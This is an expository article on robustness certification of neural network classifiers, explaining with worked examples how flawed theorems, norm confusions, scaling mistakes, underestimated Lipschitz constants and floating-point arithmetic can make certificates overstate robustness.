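# Unsound local-robustness certificates: how flaws in certification methods overstate the robustness of neural networks

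## What a robustness certificate promises and where it can fail

A neural network classifier computes a score for each possible class of an input, such as an image, and outputs the class with the highest score. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that very small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can change that output. Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually showed that a new defence withstood the known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakened it. Robustness certification is an attempt to end this cycle. A certifier computes a proof that no sufficiently small change to a given input can alter the class, whatever method is used to find the change.

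### Local robustness, and a case worked by hand

Write N(x) for the vector of scores that a network N gives to an input x, and argmax N(x) for the position of the largest score, which is the predicted class. The network is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x).

The inputs x′ that satisfy the condition on the left form the ε-ball around x. Its shape depends on the norm ‖·‖ used to measure the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all coordinates. In two dimensions, the three balls are a circle, a square and a diamond.

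A certificate is a claim that the network is locally robust at x up to a stated distance, called the certified radius. The procedure that issues the certificate is meant to prove this claim. Most certifiers work with margins. The margin against a competing class is the winning class's score minus the competitor's, and if every margin stays positive throughout the ball of the certified radius around x, the predicted class cannot change. In the survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) therefore treat verification as a minimisation problem, in which the certifier finds the smallest margin in the ball, or a number that is certainly below it, and checks that it exceeds zero.

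A robustness certificate for a linear classifier can be checked by hand. Suppose a classifier on the plane has two class scores, f₁(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ and f₂(x) = 5 − x₁ − 3x₂. The margin of class 1 over class 2 is g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the decision boundary is the line where g is zero. At the input (2, 1) the scores are 5 and 0, so class 1 wins by a margin of 5. The fastest rate at which g can fall per unit of Euclidean distance is the length of its coefficient vector (3, 4), which is √(9 + 16) = 5. The nearest boundary point, (1.4, 0.2), is therefore at distance 5/5 = 1. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.9 at (2, 1) is true, but one of radius 1.1 is false, because the point (1.37, 0.16) is at distance 1.05 and g is −0.25 there. Under the ℓ∞ norm, both coordinates can change by the full ε at once, so g can fall by 7ε and the boundary is only 5/7 ≈ 0.71 away.

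A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. A certifier that rejects every input is therefore sound, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls it vacuous. A verifier is a certifier that analyses the network over a whole region of inputs, and it is complete if it proves every robustness property that is true. A certificate is false if some input inside its radius is a counterexample. Unsoundness is a property of the certifier rather than of any single certificate, so an unsound certifier may issue thousands of true certificates and only a handful of false ones.

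The usual summary figure is verified robust accuracy (VRA), the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at a fixed ε. If the certifier is sound, VRA is a lower bound on the network's real robust accuracy on those inputs. An attack gives an upper bound, because any input for which it finds an adversarial example is not robust. In a few cases the two bounds have met. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports such a case for a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, 4.38% of the test images had an adversarial example and all the others received a certificate.

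On larger problems, verifiers leave some images undecided. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a network trained to be certifiable on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classifies 83.54% of test images correctly, and a leading verifier certifies 66.04% at an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255, which is two steps of an 8-bit colour channel. On another 6.58% of the images, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer, so the true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a network of the same design, the certified share at 8/255 is 35.49%.

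If a certifier is unsound, its verified robust accuracy (VRA) is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the real robust accuracy. The VRA can exceed the real value by any amount, and readers cannot detect this from the VRA alone.

### Four families of methods

Bound propagation computes ranges for the network's neurons over the whole ε-ball. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, each input coordinate becomes an interval. The certifier computes the lowest and highest value each neuron in the first layer could take, feeds those intervals to the next layer, and continues to the output. If the resulting lower bound on each margin is positive, it issues a certificate. Intervals don't record how neurons depend on each other, so the computed ranges can be too wide. If two neurons both equal x, with x between 1 and 3, their difference is always 0, yet interval arithmetic gives the range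 from −2 to 2. Refined versions carry linear functions of the input instead of plain numbers, which gives tighter ranges but takes more computation. All of these methods are incomplete, so a failure to certify may mean that the input is not robust or only that the ranges were too wide.

Complete verifiers analyze the network exactly. Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU, the activation function y = max(x, 0), which is linear on either side of zero and bends at zero. Tjeng and colleagues encode each ReLU whose input x may lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0 with a binary variable a and four inequalities: y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a and y ≥ 0. Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and a = 0 forces y = 0. A mixed-integer programming solver then searches for an input in the ball that changes the class, and if none exists the input is robust. SMT solvers (satisfiability modulo theories, an extension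 of logical satisfiability to arithmetic) treat the same question as a formula. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, for instance one ReLU active or inactive, until fast bound propagation settles each case. The problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time grows very quickly with network size, and under a time limit a complete verifier leaves some questions open just as an incomplete one does. In 2026 the strongest tools in the competition used branch and bound, with linear bound propagation running on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track.

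Lipschitz-margin certification replaces the search by one inequality. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. If L is such a limit for the margin m against a competing class, then moving the input by at most ε lowers that margin by at most L·ε, and the input is robust whenever

m(x) > L·ε

holds for every competitor. In the linear example L is 5. For a deep network the certifier multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices, the spectral norm being the most a matrix can stretch a vector in Euclidean length; a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors and so contributes a factor of 1. The certifier computes the constants once, after which each certificate costs one run of the network and a comparison. Murray puts the check at milliseconds per input and notes that recent work applies it to networks with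 billions of parameters. The product tends to be very pessimistic for ordinary networks, so the method depends on training that keeps L small and the margins large.

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, running an ordinary network on each copy and taking a majority vote. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the ℓ2 radius within which the winner cannot change. The method doesn't require knowledge of the network's internals, and it worked on ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs in a thousand classes, when exact methods could still handle only small images. However, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the underlying network. It is also probabilistic, because the certifier uses only a sample of the noise and may wrongly certify a non-robust input with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

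### Floating-point arithmetic

The inequalities above are about real numbers, but computers almost always use floating-point numbers, which have the form s·2ᵉ. The significand s has a fixed number of significant bits, and the exponent e sets the scale. Single precision (float32), the common format for running networks, has 24 significant bits, and double precision (float64) has 53. Both counts include a leading bit that is not stored. Computers round any result that needs more bits. With p significant bits and rounding to the nearest number, the relative error of one operation is at most the unit roundoff, u = 2⁻ᵖ, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁶ in double.

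This guarantee does not hold close to zero. A result too small for the normal range of exponents underflows. Either it loses significant bits one by one (gradual underflow), or the hardware replaces it with zero (flush-to-zero). In single precision, 2⁻⁸⁰ times 2⁻⁸⁰ is exactly 0, a relative error of 100%.

Rounding also makes the result of addition depend on the order of the terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right in double precision, it yields 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 significant bits and rounds back to 2⁵³. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it yields 1. A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums, and parallel hardware may evaluate them in an order that varies between machines or between runs.

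### What has to hold for a certificate to be true

A certificate depends on a theorem stating that certain numbers imply robustness, an algorithm that produces those numbers, code that implements the algorithm, and the arithmetic in which the code runs. It also assumes that the network, which runs in some arithmetic too, is the one the theorem describes. A fault in any one of these can put a counterexample inside the certified radius, however carefully the others were done.

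The theorem can be correct and still not apply. The Lipschitz-margin inequality requires a finite L, but Brau and colleagues point out that the standard attention layer, the core of the transformer networks behind language models, has none over unbounded inputs. Hypotheses can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. Some methods obtain L from gradients, which software computes by the chain rule. The chain rule is only guaranteed for smooth functions, and ReLU networks are not smooth. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) illustrates this by writing the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The function's slope is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library returns 2 at zero.

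To err on the safe side, a Lipschitz certification algorithm has to approach the spectral norm from above, but the widely used power iteration approaches it from below. In the linear example, a program that returned a norm of 4 instead of 5 would certify a radius of 1.25, even though the point (1.37, 0.16) lies within that radius and is classified differently.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, observe that most certification methods come with pen-and-paper proofs, which do not rule out bugs in the program people run. They found exploitable faults in an earlier certifier for so-called globally robust networks, and wrote a replacement whose code is checked against the definition of robustness by a proof tool, Dafny. Such checking is rare, partly because it takes roughly ten times the effort of writing the program. Eight of the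 thirteen tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The counts run from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a newcomer called Agate, whose developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The counts include both false certificates and invalid counterexamples, so they measure software unreliability in general more than unsoundness.

Murray stresses that arithmetic can invalidate a certificate in two places. The first is the certifier's own calculation, which can round a bound the wrong way. Exact fractions or outward rounding (lower bounds down, upper bounds up) prevent this, but they don't address the second, which is the arithmetic the network itself uses when it runs. If a certifier models the network in real-number arithmetic, its proof doesn't cover the deployed network, even if the certifier's calculations are perfect. Murray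 gives counterexamples to certificates from Tobler and colleagues' verified program that arise for this reason.

Verifiers usually lack the details that determine how far the deployed network departs from the one in the theorem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the common file formats for exchanging networks hide floating-point types and numerical optimisations. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number model, from practical soundness, which concerns the network in its environment. They know of no verifier that achieves practical soundness when the order of operations can vary at random.

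Even refuting a certificate requires deciding which implementation of the network to test. The competition's organisers now run every claimed counterexample through one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a CPU. If a counterexample changes the class only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the outputs, the tool that found it gets full points, but the result does not count against a tool that certified the same property. Earlier editions also applied the tolerance to the input region, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both be accepted as correct. The organisers concede that their fix makes verdicts in borderline cases reproducible but does not ensure that they hold for every implementation.

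### Neighbours of the unsound certificate

People criticize certificates for problems other than unsoundness, most often for being too small. In the linear example, a certifier that bounds the two scores separately, rather than their difference, gets L = √5 + √10 ≈ 5.40 and a radius of 0.93. The true distance is 1, so the certificate is correct but loose. The gap is much larger for real networks. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact local Lipschitz constants for small networks and compared them with the crude bound that multiplies the norms of the layers. On average, the crude bound was about three times too large on networks that separate handwritten 1s from 7s, and eleven times too large on synthetic data, which would shrink a certified radius to a third or an eleventh of what the exact constant would give. Some looseness is unavoidable. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP,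 no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would prove.

A robustness estimate can be hard to tell from a certificate because both can use the same mathematics. The best-known example is CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It starts from a valid theorem that the smallest change that alters the class is at least the minimum, over all competing classes, of the margin divided by that margin's Lipschitz constant near the input. Nobody could compute that constant for large networks, so CLEVER estimates it. The program samples random points in a ball around the input, measures the steepness of the margin at each, and keeps the largest value from every batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these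 maxima, because extreme value theory gives this type of distribution for maxima with a finite upper limit. The fitted upper limit replaces the constant in the theorem. The exact constant would give a proven bound, but the fitted value gives only a plausible estimate, which is too high if the fitted value is too low.

Within months, Ian Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a counterexample in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). The counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a fragile network, rounding each input value up to the nearest of 255 levels. The network behaves almost as before and is just as fragile, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the slope at randomly sampled points is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. A true staircase violates the theorem's assumption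 of Lipschitz continuity, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which satisfy it. If the ramps are narrow enough, random sampling will miss them with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. He added that rounding can flatten slopes in the same way inside an ordinary network, and that CLEVER doesn't detect when this happens.

In reply, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers who know what their network contains. Such a designer can treat the staircase as the identity function when computing gradients. On an ImageNet network with inputs cut to 3 bits per colour channel, the adjusted score did not rise; against the closest competing class, it fell from 0.142 to 0.102. An informed user can therefore avoid being misled by the staircase in practice, but the main objection remains because the adjusted score is still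 an estimate from samples.

Later measurements support this. Compared with Jordan and Dimakis's exact values, CLEVER's constant was on average 37% too low on the handwritten digits, which would make the implied radius more than 50% too large, and 28% too high on synthetic data. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports much closer agreement between CLEVER and a validated method, with an average error of about −1%. During the training of one network, however, CLEVER's estimate jumped to about 127 at one step, while at every other step it was below 4. Only the validated method could show that the jump was an error. This error was in the harmless direction, because it made the implied radius too small.

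CLEVER is still not an unsound certifier, because its authors presented it as an estimator. Confusion arises when others describe it. The manual of a widely used software library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), says that CLEVER estimates a lower bound γ, but then explains that any change smaller than γ leaves the class the same, which is the definition of a certificate. SobolBox, a similar entrant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs and declares a property proved when the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer states that these verdicts are unsound.

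An attack may also succeed without contradicting any certificate, by going outside the certified radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, changed images by amounts far larger than this radius but kept the changes smooth and nearly uniform in colour, so that a person hardly notices them. They moved each image far inside the region that the network assigns to a wrong class. The certifier then found the same wrong class all around the altered image and issued a certificate. For smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the altered images received an average radius of 0.65, against 0.47 for untouched ones. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the altered images received the smaller average radius, 0.38 against 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues call these certificates "spoofed" and grant that they remain technically correct. Local robustness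 requires only that the network give the same answer at nearby inputs, even if that answer is wrong.

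## Measuring the perturbation in the wrong norm or on the wrong scale

A certified radius is a length, so it must be stated with a norm and a unit. A certifier can compute the margin and the Lipschitz constant correctly and still report a false radius if it combines them with the formula for another norm, or if the input coordinates are on a different scale from the one the reader assumes. Published corrections of such mistakes are hard to find. The erratum to *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), for instance, concerns a different fault, a layer whose Lipschitz constant was not 1 as claimed. The overstated radii below are therefore illustrations, not flaws found in published certifiers.

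### Two scores can move at once

In the linear example, the constant 5 applied to the margin itself. Many certifiers start instead from a constant L for the network as a whole, which turns an input x into a vector F(x) of class scores:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ₚ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ₚ for all x and x′.

The ℓp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its coordinates' absolute values. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows.

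Suppose the winning class leads its closest competitor by a margin m. The smallest change in the scores that closes this gap lowers the winner by m/2 and raises the competitor by m/2. Its ℓp length is (2·(m/2)ᵖ)^(1/p), which simplifies to m/2^(1/q) if q is the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. The scores move at most L times as far as the input, so the class cannot change within

radius = m / (L·2^(1/q)).

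*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) bounds the change in the margin with Hölder's inequality, by which a dot product a·b is at most ‖a‖_q·‖b‖ₚ when 1/p + 1/q = 1. The margin is the dot product of the scores with a vector that has a 1 for the winner, a −1 for the competitor and zeros elsewhere. The ℓq norm of that vector is 2^(1/q), so the margin changes by at most 2^(1/q) times the ℓp norm of the change in the scores. This factor is 1 when the change in the scores is measured in the ℓ1 norm, √2 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞.

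The identity map on the plane, whose two scores are the coordinates x₁ and x₂, shows the effect of omitting the factor. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 in every ℓp norm. At (1, 0) the margin is 1, so a certifier that omits the factor reports a radius of 1. The decision boundary is the diagonal x₁ = x₂, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.707 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5, so the reported radius is 41% too large in ℓ2 and twice the true one in ℓ∞. The point (0.4, 0.6) is a counterexample in both norms, since it belongs to class 2 and lies within the reported radius, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.85 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.6. With the factor included, the formula gives exactly 0.707 and 0.5. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that the guarantee is tight, meaning that no one can prove a larger radius from L and the margin alone.

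The same factor appears in print in several forms, which makes it easy to copy wrongly. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) multiplies L by 2^((p−1)/p), and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) multiplies the margin by 2^((1−p)/p), both correctly. A programmer who applied one paper's exponent to the quantity the other multiplies would get twice the correct radius in ℓ2 and four times the correct radius in ℓ∞.

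Brau and colleagues published a much smaller error. They cite the 2019 theorem for their proof, but that theorem requires the margin to be strictly greater than 2^(1/q)·L·ε, while their version covers all changes up to and including the radius. At exactly that radius the scores can tie, as they do at (0.5, 0.5) in the example, and the class then depends on how the software breaks ties. The error affects only the surface of the ball, and shrinking the radius by any amount fixes it.

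A certifier needs the factor if its Lipschitz constant applies to the scores rather than to the margin. Murray's constants apply to margins and so already allow for both scores changing, which is why the check m > L·ε needs no factor. Other methods bound each score separately. *ANCER* (2021), for example, assumes that every score is L-Lipschitz. This is weaker than assuming that the score vector is L-Lipschitz, and it makes √2 too small even in the ℓ2 norm. For example, the scores x₁ and −x₁ each have a constant of 1, but their difference, 2x₁, has a constant of 2. At (1, 0) the margin is 2 and the boundary is at distance 1, but dividing the margin by √2 would give a certified radius of 1.41. When all scores share the same constant L, the safe divisor is 2L in every norm.

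### Gradients belong in the dual norm

Many certifiers obtain L from the gradient of a margin, which lists how fast the margin changes along each input coordinate. For a small change δ, the margin moves by the dot product of the gradient and δ. By Hölder's inequality, this is at most the ℓq norm of the gradient times the ℓp norm of δ, where ℓq is called the dual of ℓp. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, because an attacker who may change every coordinate by ε can move the margin by ε times the absolute slope in each coordinate, and these changes add up. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, which may be why the distinction between a norm and its dual is easy to overlook.

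This is why the ℓ∞ radius of the linear classifier from the introduction was 5/(3 + 4). A certifier that also measured the classifier's gradient, (3, 4), in the ℓ∞ norm would get 4 instead of 7 and report a radius of 5/4 = 1.25. That certificate would be false, because lowering both coordinates of the input (2, 1) by 0.8 gives (1.2, 0.2), where the margin is −0.6.

| Size of the change measured in | Gradient measured in | Factor 2^(1/q) | Identity map at (1, 0): distance to boundary | Linear classifier at (2, 1): distance to boundary |
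|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

In two dimensions, the confusion can at most double the radius. In n dimensions, the ℓ1 norm of a gradient can be up to n times its ℓ∞ norm, and it reaches n times when all the slopes are equally steep. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so n is 3,072.

Papers also differ in how they name Lipschitz constants. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* follows the usual convention and names the constant after the norm that measures the inputs, whereas *ANCER* names it after the norm of the gradient. A function that is "1-Lipschitz under ℓ1" therefore yields an ℓ1 certificate under the first convention and an ℓ∞ certificate under the second. Both papers are mathematically consistent, but someone who carries a constant from one to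 the other can certify the wrong ball.

The dual norm also appears in certifiers that never compute a Lipschitz constant. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), the lower bound on the margin contains the term −ε‖ν‖, where ν is a vector of input sensitivities obtained by running a linear companion network backwards. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this norm must be ℓ1. Computing it exactly takes a pass through the companion network for every input coordinate, so during training the method estimates it from random projections, using a median. The estimate can fall below the true norm, which would make the lower bound on the margin too high. A certificate needs either the exact value, which the method can compute at test time, or an estimator with a proven error probability.

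### Converting a radius from one norm to another

For any change δ to an input with n coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n·‖δ‖∞.

The ℓ2 ball of radius r fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius r, which is a cube, so an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r is also a valid ℓ2 certificate of radius r. The converse does not hold, because the cube's corners lie outside the ℓ2 ball, at distance r√n from the center, where n is the number of input dimensions. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees robustness only up to radius r/√n in the ℓ∞ norm.

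Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius without dividing by √n, where n is the number of input dimensions, overstates the guaranteed radius by a factor of √n. This factor is 28 for MNIST, whose images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and about 55 for CIFAR-10. A particular network may be more robust than the correctly converted radius shows, but the true ℓ∞ radius can be smaller than the ℓ2 radius by the full factor of √n, for instance when a linear margin has equal coefficients on all pixels. Multiplying an ℓ∞ radius by √n to obtain an ℓ2 radius can overstate the guaranteed radius by up to the same factor.

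*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) correctly converts between norms to compare its ℓ∞ certificates with the ℓ2 certificates of randomized smoothing. It uses the ℓ2 radius needed to cover a given ℓ∞ cube on CIFAR-10, which is 0.4347 for an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255 and 1.739 for 8/255. Two earlier smoothing papers had reported certified accuracies of 24% and 25.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, just enough to cover the second cube. These accuracies are valid lower bounds on ℓ∞ robustness, but probably pessimistic, because the cube fills only part of the ball. At 16/255, smoothing certified no more than the 10% accuracy that a constant guess would achieve.

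An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.009, or 2.3 steps of an 8-bit channel. Misreading it as an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 leads to an absurd result. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker could change any image into the same uniform grey. Two images of different classes therefore cannot both have such a certificate, because the grey image lies in both balls.

With smaller radii, there is no such warning. On MNIST, 0.3 is a common test radius in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. In one of Murray's experiments, a certifier passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 distance of 0.3. For ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, the best single network in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* had a robust error of 43.10%, so the method could prove at least 56.90% of the images both robust and correctly classified. The networks and training methods differ, but so do the tasks. The ℓ∞ ball includes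 points at an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, while the ℓ2 certificate guarantees robustness in the ℓ∞ norm only up to a radius of less than three steps of an 8-bit channel. A table that listed both results under "ε = 0.3" would be badly misleading even if every figure in it were correct.

### Pixels and standardised pixels

Image classifiers usually standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean from every pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation s. The division multiplies distances by 1/s, so a radius r computed after this step is only s·r in pixel units. If s is about 0.25, a reader who takes r to be in pixel units overstates the certified radius by a factor of about four.

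Real values of s make the error slightly worse. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) lists standard deviations of 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010 for the three colour channels of CIFAR-10, and between 0.224 and 0.229 for ImageNet. A mislabelled radius would be about five times too large on CIFAR-10 and four and a half times too large on ImageNet. The paper avoids this by making standardisation the first layer of the network and adding the noise before it. If the noise had been added after standardisation, a standard deviation of 0.5 would have been only 0.1 in pixel units on CIFAR-10, and both the accuracy and the certified radii would have looked better than they were.

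When the channels have different standard deviations, a ball of radius r in standardised coordinates becomes an ellipsoid in pixel coordinates. The safe pixel radius is the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis, which is r times the smallest standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, using a different channel's standard deviation changes the result by at most 1.5%, but on tabular data, where one column may vary by thousandths and another by thousands, using a different column's can change it by several orders of magnitude.

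A Lipschitz certifier can instead include the stretch in L. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) does this for batch normalisation, a layer that standardises values inside the network and then multiplies each by a learned factor γ. It bounds the layer's constant by the largest value of |γ|/√(σ² + ε) over all coordinates, where σ² is the variance and ε is here a small number that prevents division by zero. Input standardisation is the same operation with γ = 1. The certificate is unsound if neither L nor the final radius is corrected, and correcting both is sound but makes the certified radius five times smaller than necessary on CIFAR-10.

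Attacks can easily miss this kind of mistake. An attack that also runs on standardised inputs searches the ball where the certificate is true, so it finds no adversarial example. A meaningful test has to start from the stored image and measure the change in the units used in the certificate.

### Constants that hold only for bounded inputs

Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that the standard attention layer has no Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. The layer receives a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of them all. The weights come from products of tokens with one another, so a change to one token is multiplied by the size of the others, which has no bound.

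Two tokens with a single coordinate each, a and b, are enough to show the effect. With all learned weights set to 1, the output for the first token is

b + (a − b)·s(a(a − b)), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

At a = 0, its slope with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4. For b = 10 the slope is 25.5, and for b = 100 it is 2,500.5. Any constant for this layer is therefore valid only up to some limit on the size of the tokens, and so is any certificate that relies on that constant.

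A slope bound that holds only on a limited range of inputs can give an unsound radius even for an input within that range, because the ball around the input may reach outside it. Take the margin m(x) = 4 − x², where x is a single number. Its slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the margin is 3, so a certifier using the constant 2 would report a radius of 1.5, but the true boundary is at x = 2, only 1 away. A sound certifier would use the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, which is 2(1 + r) for a radius r, and would report about 0.82. It could also keep the constant 2 and restrict the claim to perturbed inputs between −1 and 1. That claim is true, but it protects a deployed system only if the system rejects inputs outside that range.

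For pixels, the file format supplies such a limit. The inputs to an attention layer deep inside a network have no built-in limit, so the certifier must first prove how large the outputs of the preceding layers can get. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales each token. Brau and colleagues point out that its gain grows without limit as the variance within a token approaches zero, so the certifier may also need a lower limit on that variance.

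Researchers have also made attention itself Lipschitz by replacing the product of two tokens with their negative squared distance, though the bound gets worse as sequences get longer. LipsFormer replaces every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz version. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A true certificate for a heavily altered image

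The spoofed certificates of Ghiasi and colleagues also depend on the fact that a change can be barely visible and still move an image far outside its certified ℓ2 ball. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. Brightening each of them by 2/255, which hardly anyone would notice, is a change of ℓ2 length 3.04, about five times the average certified radius of the unmodified images in their experiment.

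The altered image's certificate covers a ball centred on that image. The original image lies outside this ball, so it doesn't refute the certificate. The attack provides no other counterexample, so it doesn't show that the certifier is unsound. By contrast, a certifier that measured distance in the wrong norm or units could certify a ball that contains a counterexample.

Benchmark figures don't show this weakness because they are computed using the correct labels. The formula in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* sets the radius of every misclassified input to zero. A deployed certifier has no labels, so it certifies wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

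## Lipschitz constants that come out too small

A Lipschitz constant that is too small inflates the certified radius, so the certificate can be false even if the norm and the units are right. An overestimate only makes the radius smaller than necessary. The constant is usually a product with one factor per layer, so small errors compound. If the norm of each of 27 layers is underestimated by 1%, the product is 24% too low and every radius is 31% too large.

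### A false theorem about pairs of neurons

Multiplying the norms of the layers usually gives a constant far above the true one. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) proposed a tighter method, LipSDP. It replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function satisfies, and searches for a combination of these inequalities that implies a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

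The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1. If a neuron's input changes by Δx, its output therefore changes by some Δy that has the same sign (or is zero) and is no larger. A single inequality expresses both facts:

Δy·(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0.

Suppose the certifier finds a number ρ and a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

‖change in output‖² + 2·Σ λᵢ·Δyᵢ·(Δxᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≤ ρ·‖change in input‖²

holds for all possible changes. The sum is never negative, so the squared change in the output is at most ρ times the squared change in the input, and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Finding the smallest such ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum.

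With more inequalities to combine, the program can reach a smaller ρ. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore added one for every pair of neurons, reasoning that all neurons apply the same function:

(Δy₁ − Δy₂)·((Δx₁ − Δx₂) − (Δy₁ − Δy₂)) ≥ 0.

This inequality is false. For example, if an active ReLU has input 1, an inactive ReLU has input −2, and both inputs rise by 1, the active ReLU's output rises from 1 to 2 while the inactive ReLU's output stays at 0. Then Δx₁ − Δx₂ = 0 and Δy₁ − Δy₂ = 1, so the left side is 1·(0 − 1) = −1.

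Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) refuted the inequality with a counterexample of this kind in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. They report a result of −2, in a notation that doubles the expression. The vectors printed in their paper, whose inputs rise by 1.5 and 1, give −3 instead, but either value disproves the inequality because both are negative.

The original proof begins with a true statement about two points on the same curve. But the pair inequality compares changes in two neurons, each relative to its own starting point. When the ReLU curve is shifted to put the starting point at the origin, the active neuron's curve has slope 1 there, and the inactive neuron's curve is flat. The proof treats the two curves as the same, which is correct only if both neurons start from the same input.

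Pauli and colleagues also show how badly the constant can fail. Their example is a network with two hidden neurons, which computes

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

and roughly follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons give the input the same weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount, and under the false inequality their outputs would have to do so as well. Since the network subtracts one output from the other, LipSDP accepts any positive Lipschitz constant, however small. If the sign of f determined the class, the boundary would be about 1.53 away from x = 0, yet a certifier could report any radius there.

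Only the LipSDP-Network variant uses the pair inequalities. The theorem holds for LipSDP-Neuron, which has one weight per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one per layer. Later work has also excluded the pair inequalities. For example, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that its version of the theorem differs from the original because its weight matrix is diagonal, which rules out pairs.

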